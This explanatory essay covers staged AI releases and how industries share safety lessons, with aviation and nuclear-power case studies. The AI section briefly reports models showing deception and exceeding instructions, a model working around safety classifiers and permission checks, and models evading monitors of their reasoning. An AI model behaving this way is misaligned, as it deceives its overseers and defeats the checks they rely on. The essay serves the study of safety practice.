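# Private lessons from staged AI releases and shared safety learning across an industry

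## Staged release and how an industry learns from failure

Companies that train large AI models usually release a new one to successively larger groups, a practice called staged deployment. The model typically goes to the company's own staff first, then to a small group of chosen customers or testers, and to the public only if nothing alarming has turned up. Staging the release lets the developer find faults while few people are exposed to them, and change the model or stop the release before the next stage.

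After an airliner crashes, investigators publish a report that anyone can read, including the manufacturer's competitors. When a fault appears in a closed preview of an AI model, one company sees it and largely decides who else hears about it. Aviation became very safe over decades in which the whole industry learned from accidents. It is unclear whether AI developers can get safer at anything like that pace while each of them learns mostly in private.

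OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra never even reached a preview. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not release the model, after the Wall Street Journal broke the news the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model showed high levels of deception. It was also apparently willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. A competitor can take that as a warning, but it would also want to know which test exposed the fault, so it could look for the same fault in its own model, and what in the training produced it, so it could prevent it.

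### Stages, incidents and near misses

The stages differ between releases. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which tracks what AI developers disclose, lists internal deployment, work with trusted outside testers, trials that compare versions on different users, release in certain products or countries, and finally general availability, when any customer can use the model. In a limited preview, only selected users or organisations have access.

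A preview can be short. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT customers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. OpenAI planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers for longer. A model can therefore be on general sale while some of its abilities remain in limited preview.

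Developers mostly decide who gets access to their models and when. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews the main academic schemes for releasing models, which range from fully closed to fully open, and points out that all of them concern decisions a developer makes about its own interface. Governments have begun to influence these decisions too. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted the first release of its Sol model at President Trump's request, as the Winnipeg Free Press reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, saying it could not rule out unforeseen risks, especially once people combined the model with other tools.

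The vocabulary for what goes wrong is less settled. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. They define hazards as conditions in a system that could lead to harm, and use "incident" broadly for events that caused harm or could have. A narrower usage is more convenient for thinking about previews. It defines an incident as an event in which a system caused harm or broke the limits set for it, and a near miss as an event that could have become an incident but did not. Near misses can teach the same lesson with almost no harm, and a well-run preview should produce many more of them than incidents. They can also easily go unrecorded. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, noted that the public databases of AI incidents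 at that time did not track them.

A technology's failure rate tends to fall as experience with it accumulates, and a plot of that decline is its safety learning curve. If lessons spread well between companies, a newcomer can start with what the rest of the industry has learned. Otherwise, "every product team starts from zero," as McGregor (2026) put it in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI harms, because companies kept repeating one another's mistakes.

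### Cheaper lessons and fewer repetitions

Staged release limits the harm a failure does before the developer learns from it. Software engineers call a small trial release a canary. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guide for engineers, gives the example of a faulty new version that fails on 20% of the requests it handles. If every user gets that version, 20% of all requests fail, but if it receives only 5% of traffic, 1% fail. The damage is proportional to the traffic exposed, provided that engineers take about as long to detect the fault and withdraw the version in both cases.

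Staged release makes each failure smaller but doesn't change how many there are, whereas sharing reduces the number of times an industry has to learn the same lesson. Suppose five developers' models all contain the same hazard, and each developer removes it after the first failure it hears of. The industry goes through five failures if developers share nothing, but only one if sharing is complete and immediate.

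Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, told Fortune (2025) that gradual rollouts may expose the real world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them. Any trial with real users carries this risk, and the usual answer is to keep the trial small. But small trials are poor at revealing problems. Google's engineers warn that a handful of queries gives no useful signal about a service whose queries are diverse, and few services have more diverse queries than a general-purpose chatbot. A developer working alone therefore has to balance safety during the preview against the chance of learning anything from it. Sharing findings eases this trade-off because each developer can learn from other developers' trials without increasing anyone's exposure to harm.

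### A model of discovery

If a hazard appears with probability p in each session (one user's stretch of work with the model), the chance that it stays hidden through n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very nearly exp(−pn) for small p. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore about 1 − exp(−pn).

Now add the other developers. Let developer i run n_i preview sessions and let all the others together run m_i. Some share q of the others' failures reaches developer i, applies to its system and leads it to act. Call q the pass-through. The chance that developer i learns of the hazard is then

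1 − exp(−p(n_i + q × m_i)).

With q at zero a developer has only its own sessions. With q at one it is as if it had run everybody's.

In a hypothetical case, five developers each run a preview of 50,000 sessions, and a hazard appears once in 100,000 sessions. Faults this rare do concern developers. Anthropic reported that its internal monitoring caught its Mythos 5.1 model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, among other rare faults, in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored.

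| Pass-through q | Sessions that count for each developer | Chance that a given developer learns of the hazard | Upper bound on the failure rate if it has heard of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 39% | 6 per 100,000 |
| 0.25 | 100,000 | 63% | 3 per 100,000 |
| 1 | 250,000 | 92% | 1.2 per 100,000 |

The chance that at least one of the five developers encounters the hazard is 92% in every row, because sharing does not change the total of 250,000 sessions. Without sharing, all five learn of the hazard only about 1% of the time, and roughly 90% of the time some developers know about it while others do not. On average, two know and three go on to general availability without knowing. Each of those three can then expect about ten failures per million sessions. To raise its own chance of encountering the hazard from 39% to 92%, a developer would need a preview five times as large.

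The last column uses the rule of three from medical statistics, which *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explained to surgeons. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is at most about 3/n. This bound is the rate p that would leave a 5% chance of seeing no events. That chance is approximately exp(−pn), and setting it equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3.

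Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the data were still compatible with such an injury in 4 operations out of 1,000, or in 12 out of 100. Similarly, a developer whose 50,000-session preview passed without trouble can exclude only failure rates above 6 per 100,000, so it cannot rule out the hazard in the example, which occurs at 1 per 100,000. Pooling lowers the bound to 1.2 per 100,000, but only if developers also share how many sessions they ran and that nothing happened in them. A system that collects only reports of failures cannot supply that information, because a developer that reports nothing may have run a trouble-free preview or no preview at all.

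Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that the rule ignores prior knowledge, and that a deliberately cautious bound can lead to worse decisions when people later rely on it. They prefer to combine the record of no failures with prior evidence. For a new AI model, that evidence would include the faults of earlier and rival models, so their approach gives a developer one more use for other companies' findings.

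### What the model assumes

The calculation assumes that somebody notices every failure. If developers notice only half, the lone developer's 39% drops to 22%. Failures may also get harder to notice as models improve. OpenAI found that its Astra models could evade the monitors that read their written reasoning, though mainly in tests where researchers had instructed them to try.

Shared safety learning also assumes that developers face the same hazards. Companies learn little from a fault specific to another company's software, but some faults come from methods the whole field uses. According to the online newsletter *AI News*, OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that some of its training runs had accidentally let a model's written reasoning affect its reward, against company policy. Google described a similar mistake that October in its account of developing Gemini 4 Argon. The publication dates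 do not show whether Google could have learned from OpenAI's mistake in time, but the two disclosures are decent evidence that two developers can make the same mistake.

The third assumption, that sessions are alike, is probably the weakest. The organisations in a preview are hand-picked, and the public will use the model in ways those organisations did not. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, distinguish this problem from the problem of scale. A test set typically holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, so a small beta test can miss rare failures even when its users are typical.

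To address the problem of scale, they estimate the probability that each query would produce the bad behaviour, instead of recording only whether it did. The highest of these probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows, so the researchers can extend the trend beyond the sample. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. This somewhat weakens the case for sharing, since one developer can use a small test to estimate the results of a much larger one. However, the tester has to specify the behaviour in advance, so the method can only estimate how often a known kind of failure will occur. A competitor's incident could reveal a kind that nobody had thought of.

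### How lessons get out anyway

Even with no formal arrangement, q is above zero. Users talk to each other, and many use several companies' models. Staff change jobs and take their experience with them, even if their contracts forbid them to repeat some of what they know. Developers publish papers and sometimes raw evidence. Anthropic, for example, released a transcript as part of an assessment of cybersecurity incidents that involved its own models, so that others could build on its analysis.

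Outside researchers also share lessons privately with providers. For *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language models, the researcher contacted the affected providers about each failure and gave them the prompts and responses needed to reproduce it. The public version left out the most dangerous details, so a provider that was contacted could learn more than one that only read the paper.

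These routes are slow and patchy, and they work best for faults that outsiders can see, so a near miss inside a closed preview is among the least likely to reach other companies. McGregor argues that the law also gives companies a reason to stay silent, because a company that writes down the harms its products cause may be preparing evidence for the people who sue it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, treats the lack of information sharing among frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, as a gap that an institution still needs to fill. Nobody has a good figure for q in AI, though researchers have measured how much firms in other industries learn from one another's failures.

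### Four questions

The model suggests what to ask of any particular failure, in AI or elsewhere.

- Did anyone notice it?
- Whom did they tell?
- Did the lesson apply to others?
- Did those others act on it?

The question about noticing concerns the sessions themselves, and if a failure goes unnoticed there, nobody can learn from it. The other three questions each give a rate, and q, the pass-through, is the product of those rates. If half of all failures reach the other developers, and half of those both apply to them and prompt a change, q is 0.25. Since q can't be higher than the lowest rate, even a perfect reporting system has a q of zero if nobody acts on the reports.

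People can fail to act even on warnings from inside their own company. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and it withdrew the update three days later. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its post-mortem that expert testers had raised concerns before the launch and that it had gone ahead anyway. A warning from a competitor comes with less detail and is presumably even easier to dismiss.

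## Commercial aviation: published findings and binding rules

In commercial aviation, the lesson of a crash becomes binding on everyone only at the end of a long procedure. Many lessons never complete it, though people often describe the industry as one where all of them do. An aircraft manufacturer can ignore much of what accident investigators recommend, just as an AI developer can ignore a competitor's warning.

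### From investigation to design rule

The procedure begins with Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex. According to ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, the country where an accident happens must open an investigation whose only purpose is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and manufactured, and the airline's home country, may each send a representative with advisers. Those advisers often include the manufacturer's engineers, so the manufacturer learns a lot early, while its rivals mostly have to wait for the published report.

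Investigators are supposed to produce a preliminary report within 30 days, which the country in charge may keep confidential. ICAO encourages that country to publish a final report within 12 months, but many countries don't. In July 2025 three groups representing airlines, aerospace manufacturers and pilots (IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA) complained about this to ICAO's Assembly. Their paper, *Driving Safety*, reported that only 57% of 269 accidents between 2018 and 2023 had led to a final report, though some of the later investigations may have been unfinished. The groups blamed a lack of money and expertise, and pointed out that some investigators answer to a ministry or an aviation authority with interests of its own. ICAO had already amended the annex in 2019 to deal with countries that do not publish.

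In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and can recommend changes but cannot order them. *Title 49—Transportation* of the U.S. Code gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer each recommendation in writing. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026) shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations. The Secretary may accept a recommendation in full, accept part of it or refuse it, and must give reasons for a refusal. The NTSB posts both the recommendation and the answer online, so anyone can see which recommendations the government refused and why.

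The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, can go further by issuing an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product and expects the same condition in others of that design. Nobody may then operate the named aircraft, engine or part without carrying out the inspection or repair that the directive requires. The FAA's *Reduction of Fuel Tank Flammability in Transport Category Airplanes* (2008) describes a 2006 directive about a badly installed screw in the fuel pumps of Airbus A320s. The screw could work loose, fall into the pump's windings and cause a spark. The directive had no legal force for aircraft it did not name, even if they had a similar pump.

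Operators can also make mistakes when carrying out a directive. Another 2006 directive required them to inspect and protect some wiring on the MD-80, an older airliner. In April 2008 the FAA learned that some of these aircraft were flying without the protection because operators had not followed the procedure correctly.

Only a change to the design rules binds every manufacturer. Any company seeking US approval for a new airliner must meet the current standards, wherever it builds the aircraft. Aircraft types that are already approved generally stay under their original standards, so the FAA needs further rules to hold them to new ones.

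### Twelve years from TWA 800 to a rule

On July 17, 1996, TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded minutes after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Fuel vapour in its nearly empty centre tank had ignited. According to the NTSB's *In-flight Breakup Over the Atlantic Ocean*, the most likely cause was a short circuit that sent excessive voltage through the fuel gauge wiring, though investigators could not be certain. They also faulted the design assumption that keeping every ignition source out of the tank was enough to prevent explosions.

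Other aircraft had been designed with the same thinking. Investigators inspected dozens of aircraft of various models and found similar pumps, probes and wiring in many of them, along with numerous possible sources of ignition. Some parts had also deteriorated with age, which no trial of a new aircraft would have revealed. The FAA's *Boeing 747-100* notes that fuel probes on some models had passed tests at 2,000 volts when new but produced sparks at as little as 50 volts after more than 30 years in service.

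The NTSB had asked for devices to prevent fuel system explosions as early as 1971, and in 1974 the FAA proposed that airliners fill the empty space in their fuel tanks with nitrogen (inerting). According to its *Fuel Tank Ignition Prevention Measures* (1997), the FAA withdrew the proposal after an advisory committee concluded that inerting brought little benefit at great expense. An industry association had estimated the cost at $19 billion through 1996.

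In May 1990, the centre tank of a Philippine Airlines Boeing 737 exploded on the ground in Manila, killing eight people. As a precaution, operators of 737s stopped running fuel pumps for long periods in an empty centre tank. The precaution applied only to 737s, and six years later the centre tank of TWA 800, a 747, exploded. Extending the precaution to 747s might not have prevented that explosion, since investigators suspected the wiring, but a wider study of hot, empty tanks could have started in 1990.

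The NTSB took four years to issue its final report on TWA 800, but it made recommendations to the FAA well before then. In December 1996 it recommended that the FAA stop airliners from flying with explosive mixtures in their fuel tanks, and it suggested inerting as one method. Until that was possible, it wanted airlines to consider steps such as loading cooler fuel into the centre tank. In April 1997 the FAA asked the public for technical comments on these ideas and said it was not considering any regulation.

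The FAA concentrated on ignition instead. By 2001 it had issued 40 directives on fuel systems, Flight International reported, and the total eventually passed 150. In May 2001 the agency stopped going model by model. Its *Transport Airplane Fuel Tank System Design Review, Flammability Reduction* (2001) required the companies responsible for many airliner designs to show that their fuel tanks contained no sources of ignition.

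Those reviews missed some hazards, including the loose screw in the A320 and a maintenance error that left a Boeing 777 flying for more than 30 days with an open hole between its centre tank and the wheel well, where the brakes can get hot enough to ignite fuel vapour. In 2006 a Boeing 727's wing tank exploded on the ground in Bangalore. Early evidence suggested that sleeving fitted to prevent sparks had worn out prematurely and created a new danger. The FAA concluded that nobody was likely to find every source of ignition, so it turned its attention back to the vapour itself.

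Inerting had meanwhile become much cheaper. In 2001 a working group of airline and FAA representatives rejected it again because they found that the costs far exceeded the benefits, even though another empty centre tank had just exploded on a Thai Airways 737 in Bangkok. But FAA researchers then found that lowering the oxygen in a tank to 12% gave enough protection, while military systems aimed for 9% or less. They also found that the device for separating nitrogen from air worked at lower pressures than engineers had believed. In a small staged deployment, airlines tried the resulting system on two 747s and two 737s in ordinary service.

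The FAA proposed a rule in November 2005, four months after the NTSB complained, according to Claims Journal (2005), that fuel tanks were as flammable as they had been in 1996. It published the final version in July 2008. New designs had to limit how much of the time their tanks held flammable vapour, or contain the effects of an ignition. Manufacturers had to develop modifications for existing models with high-risk tanks, and airlines had to install them. Claims Journal's *New Air Safety Rule Aims to Prevent Airplane Fuel Tank Explosions* (2008) reported that the rule covered 2,730 existing aircraft and allowed nine years for the work. The rule came 12 years after the crash, and the last retrofits were due about 21 years after it.

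### Whether Boeing's accidents applied to Airbus

Airbus argued that its aircraft were safer because their newer designs already included the lessons of older ones. All the explosions in heated centre tanks had happened on Boeings. Some commenters on the proposal wanted the FAA to issue directives only for the Boeing 737 and 747.

The FAA compared the designs and disagreed. Both companies put heat-producing air conditioning equipment under the centre tank, ran fuel gauge wires alongside high-energy wiring, and bought fuel pumps from the same suppliers. Their own safety reviews had found similar numbers of ignition sources. A company has an obvious interest in finding that a rival's accident does not apply to it, but here a regulator with access to both companies' engineering could check.

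The FAA estimated that aircraft with heated centre fuel tanks suffered one explosion per 100 million flight hours before the safety work that followed TWA 800. An airline that flew such aircraft for a million hours a year would expect one explosion a century, so it could learn almost nothing about the danger from its own record. Even the pooled record, with only three accidents in 430 million hours, did not settle the rate. Many airlines took it to be one accident per 140 million hours. The FAA replied that this figure included years in which its own directives had already made the aircraft safer.

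The two sides also disagreed about how many future explosions the work on ignition would prevent. The FAA assumed 50%. Airbus suggested 75 to 90% and the airlines' trade association 90%, and they argued that at those rates inerting no longer justified its cost. Everyone was working from the same public accidents, and there were too few to settle the question. Disputes like this took up some of the 12 years, though the technology also had to improve.

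### Learning from near misses

An industry that learns only from accidents this rare will learn slowly, and it may miss lessons that someone in it has already learned. In 1974, according to NASA's history of its reporting programme, a United Airlines crew misunderstood its instructions for an approach to Dulles airport near Washington and narrowly avoided hitting a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

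The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976, grew out of that accident. Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, explains how it works in *Safe for Whom?*, a CircleID article about a proposal for a similar system in AI. Accascina once flew into restricted airspace after another radio call blocked part of an instruction, making "remain clear" sound like permission to enter. Accascina sent a report to NASA, which cannot punish anyone, rather than to the FAA or an employer. NASA protected Accascina's identity, and prompt filing brought limited immunity for an inadvertent violation. Individual reports stay confidential, but any pilot can search a database of reports with the names removed and read the bulletins NASA bases on it.

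Granting this immunity gives up some accountability to get the information. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely achieve both, because people who fear a fine keep quiet. They also found that the FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others. Coverage can be very good. They cite one estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife reach the FAA's systems. The share is presumably lower for events that are easier to overlook than a collision, such as a misheard instruction.

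Flight recorders can pick up some of what crews overlook. They also run on uneventful flights, so analysts can work out how often something happens. The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which started around 2008, combines recorder data with voluntary reports, air traffic data and maintenance records. By 2018, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), it drew on data from operators responsible for 99% of US commercial airline operations.

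ASIAS analysts learned from voluntary reports that alarms warning pilots they were too close to the ground sometimes went off when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to discount them. Nobody had crashed, and no single false alarm would have justified an investigation. The analysts worked out what set off the false alarms, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the FAA and the industry had formed in 1997, then developed two remedies. Pilots then reported fewer false alarms.

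Airlines adopt CAST's remedies voluntarily, but FAA inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identified, and may watch it more closely if it has not. By 2018 CAST's members had adopted more than 100 measures, and the latest 22 were based on ASIAS data. Both programmes are now part of the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, which also covers helicopters and private flying.

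### How much of the improvement came from sharing

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits CAST's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", but doesn't say how much of the drop came from each.

Pooled flight data can account for almost none of the fall, because ASIAS began only around the end of that decade. CAST was at work throughout, and in its early years it drew mainly on past accidents, whose lessons were already largely public. Its contribution was to get the regulator and the industry to agree on which lessons to act on first.

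Beyond that, the causes are difficult to separate. Collisions with terrain nearly disappeared from US airline operations, in large part because of the warning equipment. Engineers had to invent it, the FAA had to require it, and pilots had to train with it. Information sharing came later and depended on that equipment. It was used to make the alarms more believable, because pilots who had stopped trusting them would have benefited less from the equipment.

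There was also no comparable American airline industry without CAST to measure against. The 83% figure is best treated as an upper limit on what sharing achieved in those years. Comparing airlines that were more and less exposed to other airlines' failures gives a better estimate, and researchers have made such comparisons.

### What did not reach 737 MAX pilots

All these arrangements were in place on October 29, 2018, when a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air, an Indonesian airline, crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157.

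Both aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In both accidents that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the FAA's agreement, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed.

The day before the crash, the same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault with a different crew. Those pilots cut the electric power to the stabiliser, the part of the tail that MCAS moved, and landed safely. Indonesia's investigators found that the crew's entry in the maintenance log left out how they had regained control, and the next crew flew the aircraft without that information.

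Boeing had known of related problems for years. The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS, and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers. In 2017 it also discovered that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the aircraft. It planned to fix the alert in a later software update, and did not tell the FAA or the airlines about the problem until after the first crash.

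Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on November 6, and the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive the next day, only nine days after that crash. The directive required airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with repeated nose-down movements caused by a false sensor reading, but it did not mention MCAS. Boeing described the software to airlines a few days later, and American pilots' unions complained that they were hearing of it for the first time.

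In December 2018 the FAA estimated internally that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software because it believed the directive had reduced the risk enough for the time being. Airlines and pilots did not see the estimate, and the public learned of it only at a congressional hearing a year later.

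The Ethiopian crew cut the power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required, but could not move it by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. People had already noticed the failure, it was obviously relevant to every other MAX, and the FAA had turned part of the lesson into a binding order within days. But airlines could not assess the danger themselves, because Boeing and the FAA had withheld much of what they knew about it.

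China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash, in Ethiopia, and the FAA followed two days later. Indonesia published its final report on the first crash, the Lion Air accident, in October 2019. This was within the 12 months that ICAO encourages, but seven months after the crash in Ethiopia.

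## Nuclear power: a warning that was not passed on, and the confidential exchange that followed

Before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979, both the company that designed the reactor and the federal regulator had written warnings that operators might mishandle this kind of emergency. Neither passed them on to the plants. Nobody seems to have decided to withhold the warnings, whereas Boeing and the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

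### Davis-Besse, September 1977

Babcock and Wilcox (B&W) built reactors that heat water at a pressure high enough to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressuriser, which holds water and steam, keeps the pressure steady. If the pressure rises too far, a relief valve at the top of the tank opens to let some steam out, then closes.

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the flow of feedwater that carries heat away from the reactor's own water. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, the pressure rose, and the relief valve stuck open. Steam escaped through the valve from the top of a tank called the pressuriser, and water surged into the tank from below. The level in the tank therefore rose while the reactor as a whole was losing water. The operators had no gauge for the level in the reactor itself. The shift supervisor that day later wrote about the event (Derivan,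 in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*).

Emergency pumps had started automatically to replace the lost water. Operators learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without its cushion of steam the pressure can jump dangerously. They saw its water level rising and stopped the pumps.

About 20 minutes after the relief valve stuck, the crew closed a second valve behind it and stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9% of full power, so it had little heat to get rid of, and the core was not damaged. Power was low because operators bring a new reactor up to full power in steps, and this one had first run about six weeks earlier. The incident exposed a dangerous misunderstanding at this early stage, when it did almost no damage.

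### Where the warning stalled

Joseph Kelly, a B&W engineer who had looked into the incident, wrote to several managers that November, proposing that the company tell its customers when they could safely stop the emergency pumps. The only written reply came from the department that dealt with customers. Its writer worried about overfilling the pressuriser and thought the Davis-Besse crew had responded correctly, given their training.

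In February 1978 Bert Dunn, who ran B&W's analysis of emergency cooling, tried again with a memo to the manager of licensing. He wrote that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. After discussing the wording with the customer department, Dunn believed the instruction would go out. But the department still had doubts, and in August it asked another group of engineers to settle the question. By the following March it had no clear answer.

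President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the accident. The commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* (1979) describes two more warnings. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, pointed out the likely operator error in January 1978. Separately, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a utility, sent B&W, the NRC and the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety an analysis of how the pressuriser level could rise as the pressure fell. None of the three alerted the other plants. The Kemeny Commission also found that relief valves had stuck open nine times at B&W plants before the accident, and that B&W had not told its customers about those failures either.

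A second inquiry, which the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led for the NRC, found an even earlier case. In 1974 a relief valve had stuck open at Beznau in Switzerland, on a reactor from B&W's competitor Westinghouse, and the pressuriser level had risen misleadingly too. The operators closed off the leak within minutes. Westinghouse did not have to report foreign incidents to the NRC, which learned about Beznau only after Three Mile Island. Rogovin's team concluded that neither the industry nor the regulator had any systematic way of learning from operating experience.

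Federal rules already required B&W to report certain matters to the NRC, as its licensing manager, who had received Dunn's memo, acknowledged to the Kemeny Commission. In October 1979 the NRC began investigating whether B&W had broken the rule on reporting safety defects. But such a rule depends on someone in the company recognising a defect, and B&W's engineers were still arguing about whether the operators had done anything wrong.

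### Three Mile Island

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was close to full power when its feedwater failed at about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979. The relief valve opened and stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean it had closed. The emergency pumps started, the pressuriser level rose, and the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that logged them fell more than an hour and a half behind.

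This time the valve leaked for more than two hours. Much of the core was out of the water for long periods, and the Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal casing had failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The operators had cut back the pumps, which Kelly and Dunn had wanted B&W to tell them not to do. The Commission concluded that if they had not, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

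Little radioactive iodine escaped. The Commission estimated that the accident would cost between $1 billion and $1.86 billion if the owner could repair the reactor, but it never ran again. According to *TMI Lessons*, Devanney's critical blog post on the official inquiries, the utility later filed a $4 billion claim against the NRC for failing to tell it about Davis-Besse. In 1984 a federal appeals court ruled that the law protected the NRC from such a suit, so the agency could receive a warning, fail to pass it on and owe nothing to the company that needed it.

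The Commission also noted that American reactors had by then run for more than 400 reactor-years, and that the industry should have expected such an accident in that time, based on the figures in a 1974 federal study. At one accident per 400 reactor-years, the owner of a single reactor would have only about a one in ten chance of having one during a 40-year licence.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

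The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. No law required them to, but every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it ever since. INPO describes its current methods in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

Plants must send INPO reports of failures, mistakes and other events, the most urgent within six working days of discovery and the routine ones within 90 days. INPO analysts screen each report for lessons that apply elsewhere, then issue notices at four levels. Members must evaluate and act on the recommendations in the top two levels, and INPO checks during plant visits whether their actions have worked. The lower two levels only give information. In 1978, nobody at B&W had the job of screening reports for lessons and sending them to other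 plants, and customers would not have had to prove that they had acted on a warning.

By the time of INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), American plants were sending in more than 2,000 reports a year, or 30 to 40 each, so a plant could draw on about 60 times its own experience. One plant found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator that could have disabled the generator. Other plants read the report and inspected their own generators before any of them failed. At another plant, a team checking the response to an earlier notice found a transformer likely to fail catastrophically.

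INPO's teams visit each plant about every two years. They include staff on loan from other utilities, who take ideas back to their own companies. The team grades the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5, which INPO defined in 2007 as a substantially reduced margin of safety. It tells the utility's chief executive the grade at a closing meeting. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the best-known study of INPO, the political scientist Joseph Rees described an annual gathering where chief executives, including those with poor grades, saw the grades of every company by name.

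INPO's grades also affect what members pay for insurance, because the members let their mutual insurer read the evaluations. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to cooperate, which would make insurance hard to get, but as of 2007 it had never needed to.

### Fewer shutdowns, with several possible causes

Engineers commonly track reliability by counting scrams, the automatic emergency shutdowns of a reactor. INPO reported that a typical plant had six a year in the early 1980s and that most had none by 2007. The *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, published by the regulator (the NRC), also shows a decline, from over 500 scrams in 1985 to about 50 in fiscal 2007, or from roughly five per plant to one for every two plants. Much of the improvement came early. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) cited an industry figure showing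 a drop of almost 90% between 1980 and 1995.

INPO may well have caused much of this. The conference paper *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants* reported large differences in scram rates between plants of similar design and age. The plants with higher rates evidently had something to learn from those with lower rates, and INPO gave them a way to learn it.

But federal oversight changed in the same years. The improvements the NRC credits include at least two resident inspectors at each plant, immediate notice of serious events and the publication of more information about plant performance. The NRC also set up its own office to study operating experience and chose Carlyle Michelson, the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer whose analysis had gone unheeded, as its first head. Utilities also had a commercial motive, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.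 NEI, the industry's trade association, credits the utilities, the regulator and INPO together in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020). As with CAST in aviation, there is no outside group for comparison.

Scrams are also only a rough guide to danger. The reactor at Three Mile Island scrammed within seconds, as it should have, and the damage came afterwards. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, disputed the NRC's claim that safety had improved, pointing to "high priority" issues that had stayed open for nearly 20 years. Scrams rose again in late 2023 and early 2024, and INPO admits that its goal of halving the number of consequential events from their 2021 level is proving hard to reach.

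### Candour or an outside check

INPO sends its reports only to its members, who are not allowed to share them and who try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. The reasoning is that plant staff will talk frankly only if they trust INPO to use what they say privately and constructively. Outsiders can see some results. The American Nuclear Society's *WANO/INPO 2012 data show reduced radiation exposure* reports averages for the whole US fleet, in which a single bad plant would not stand out.

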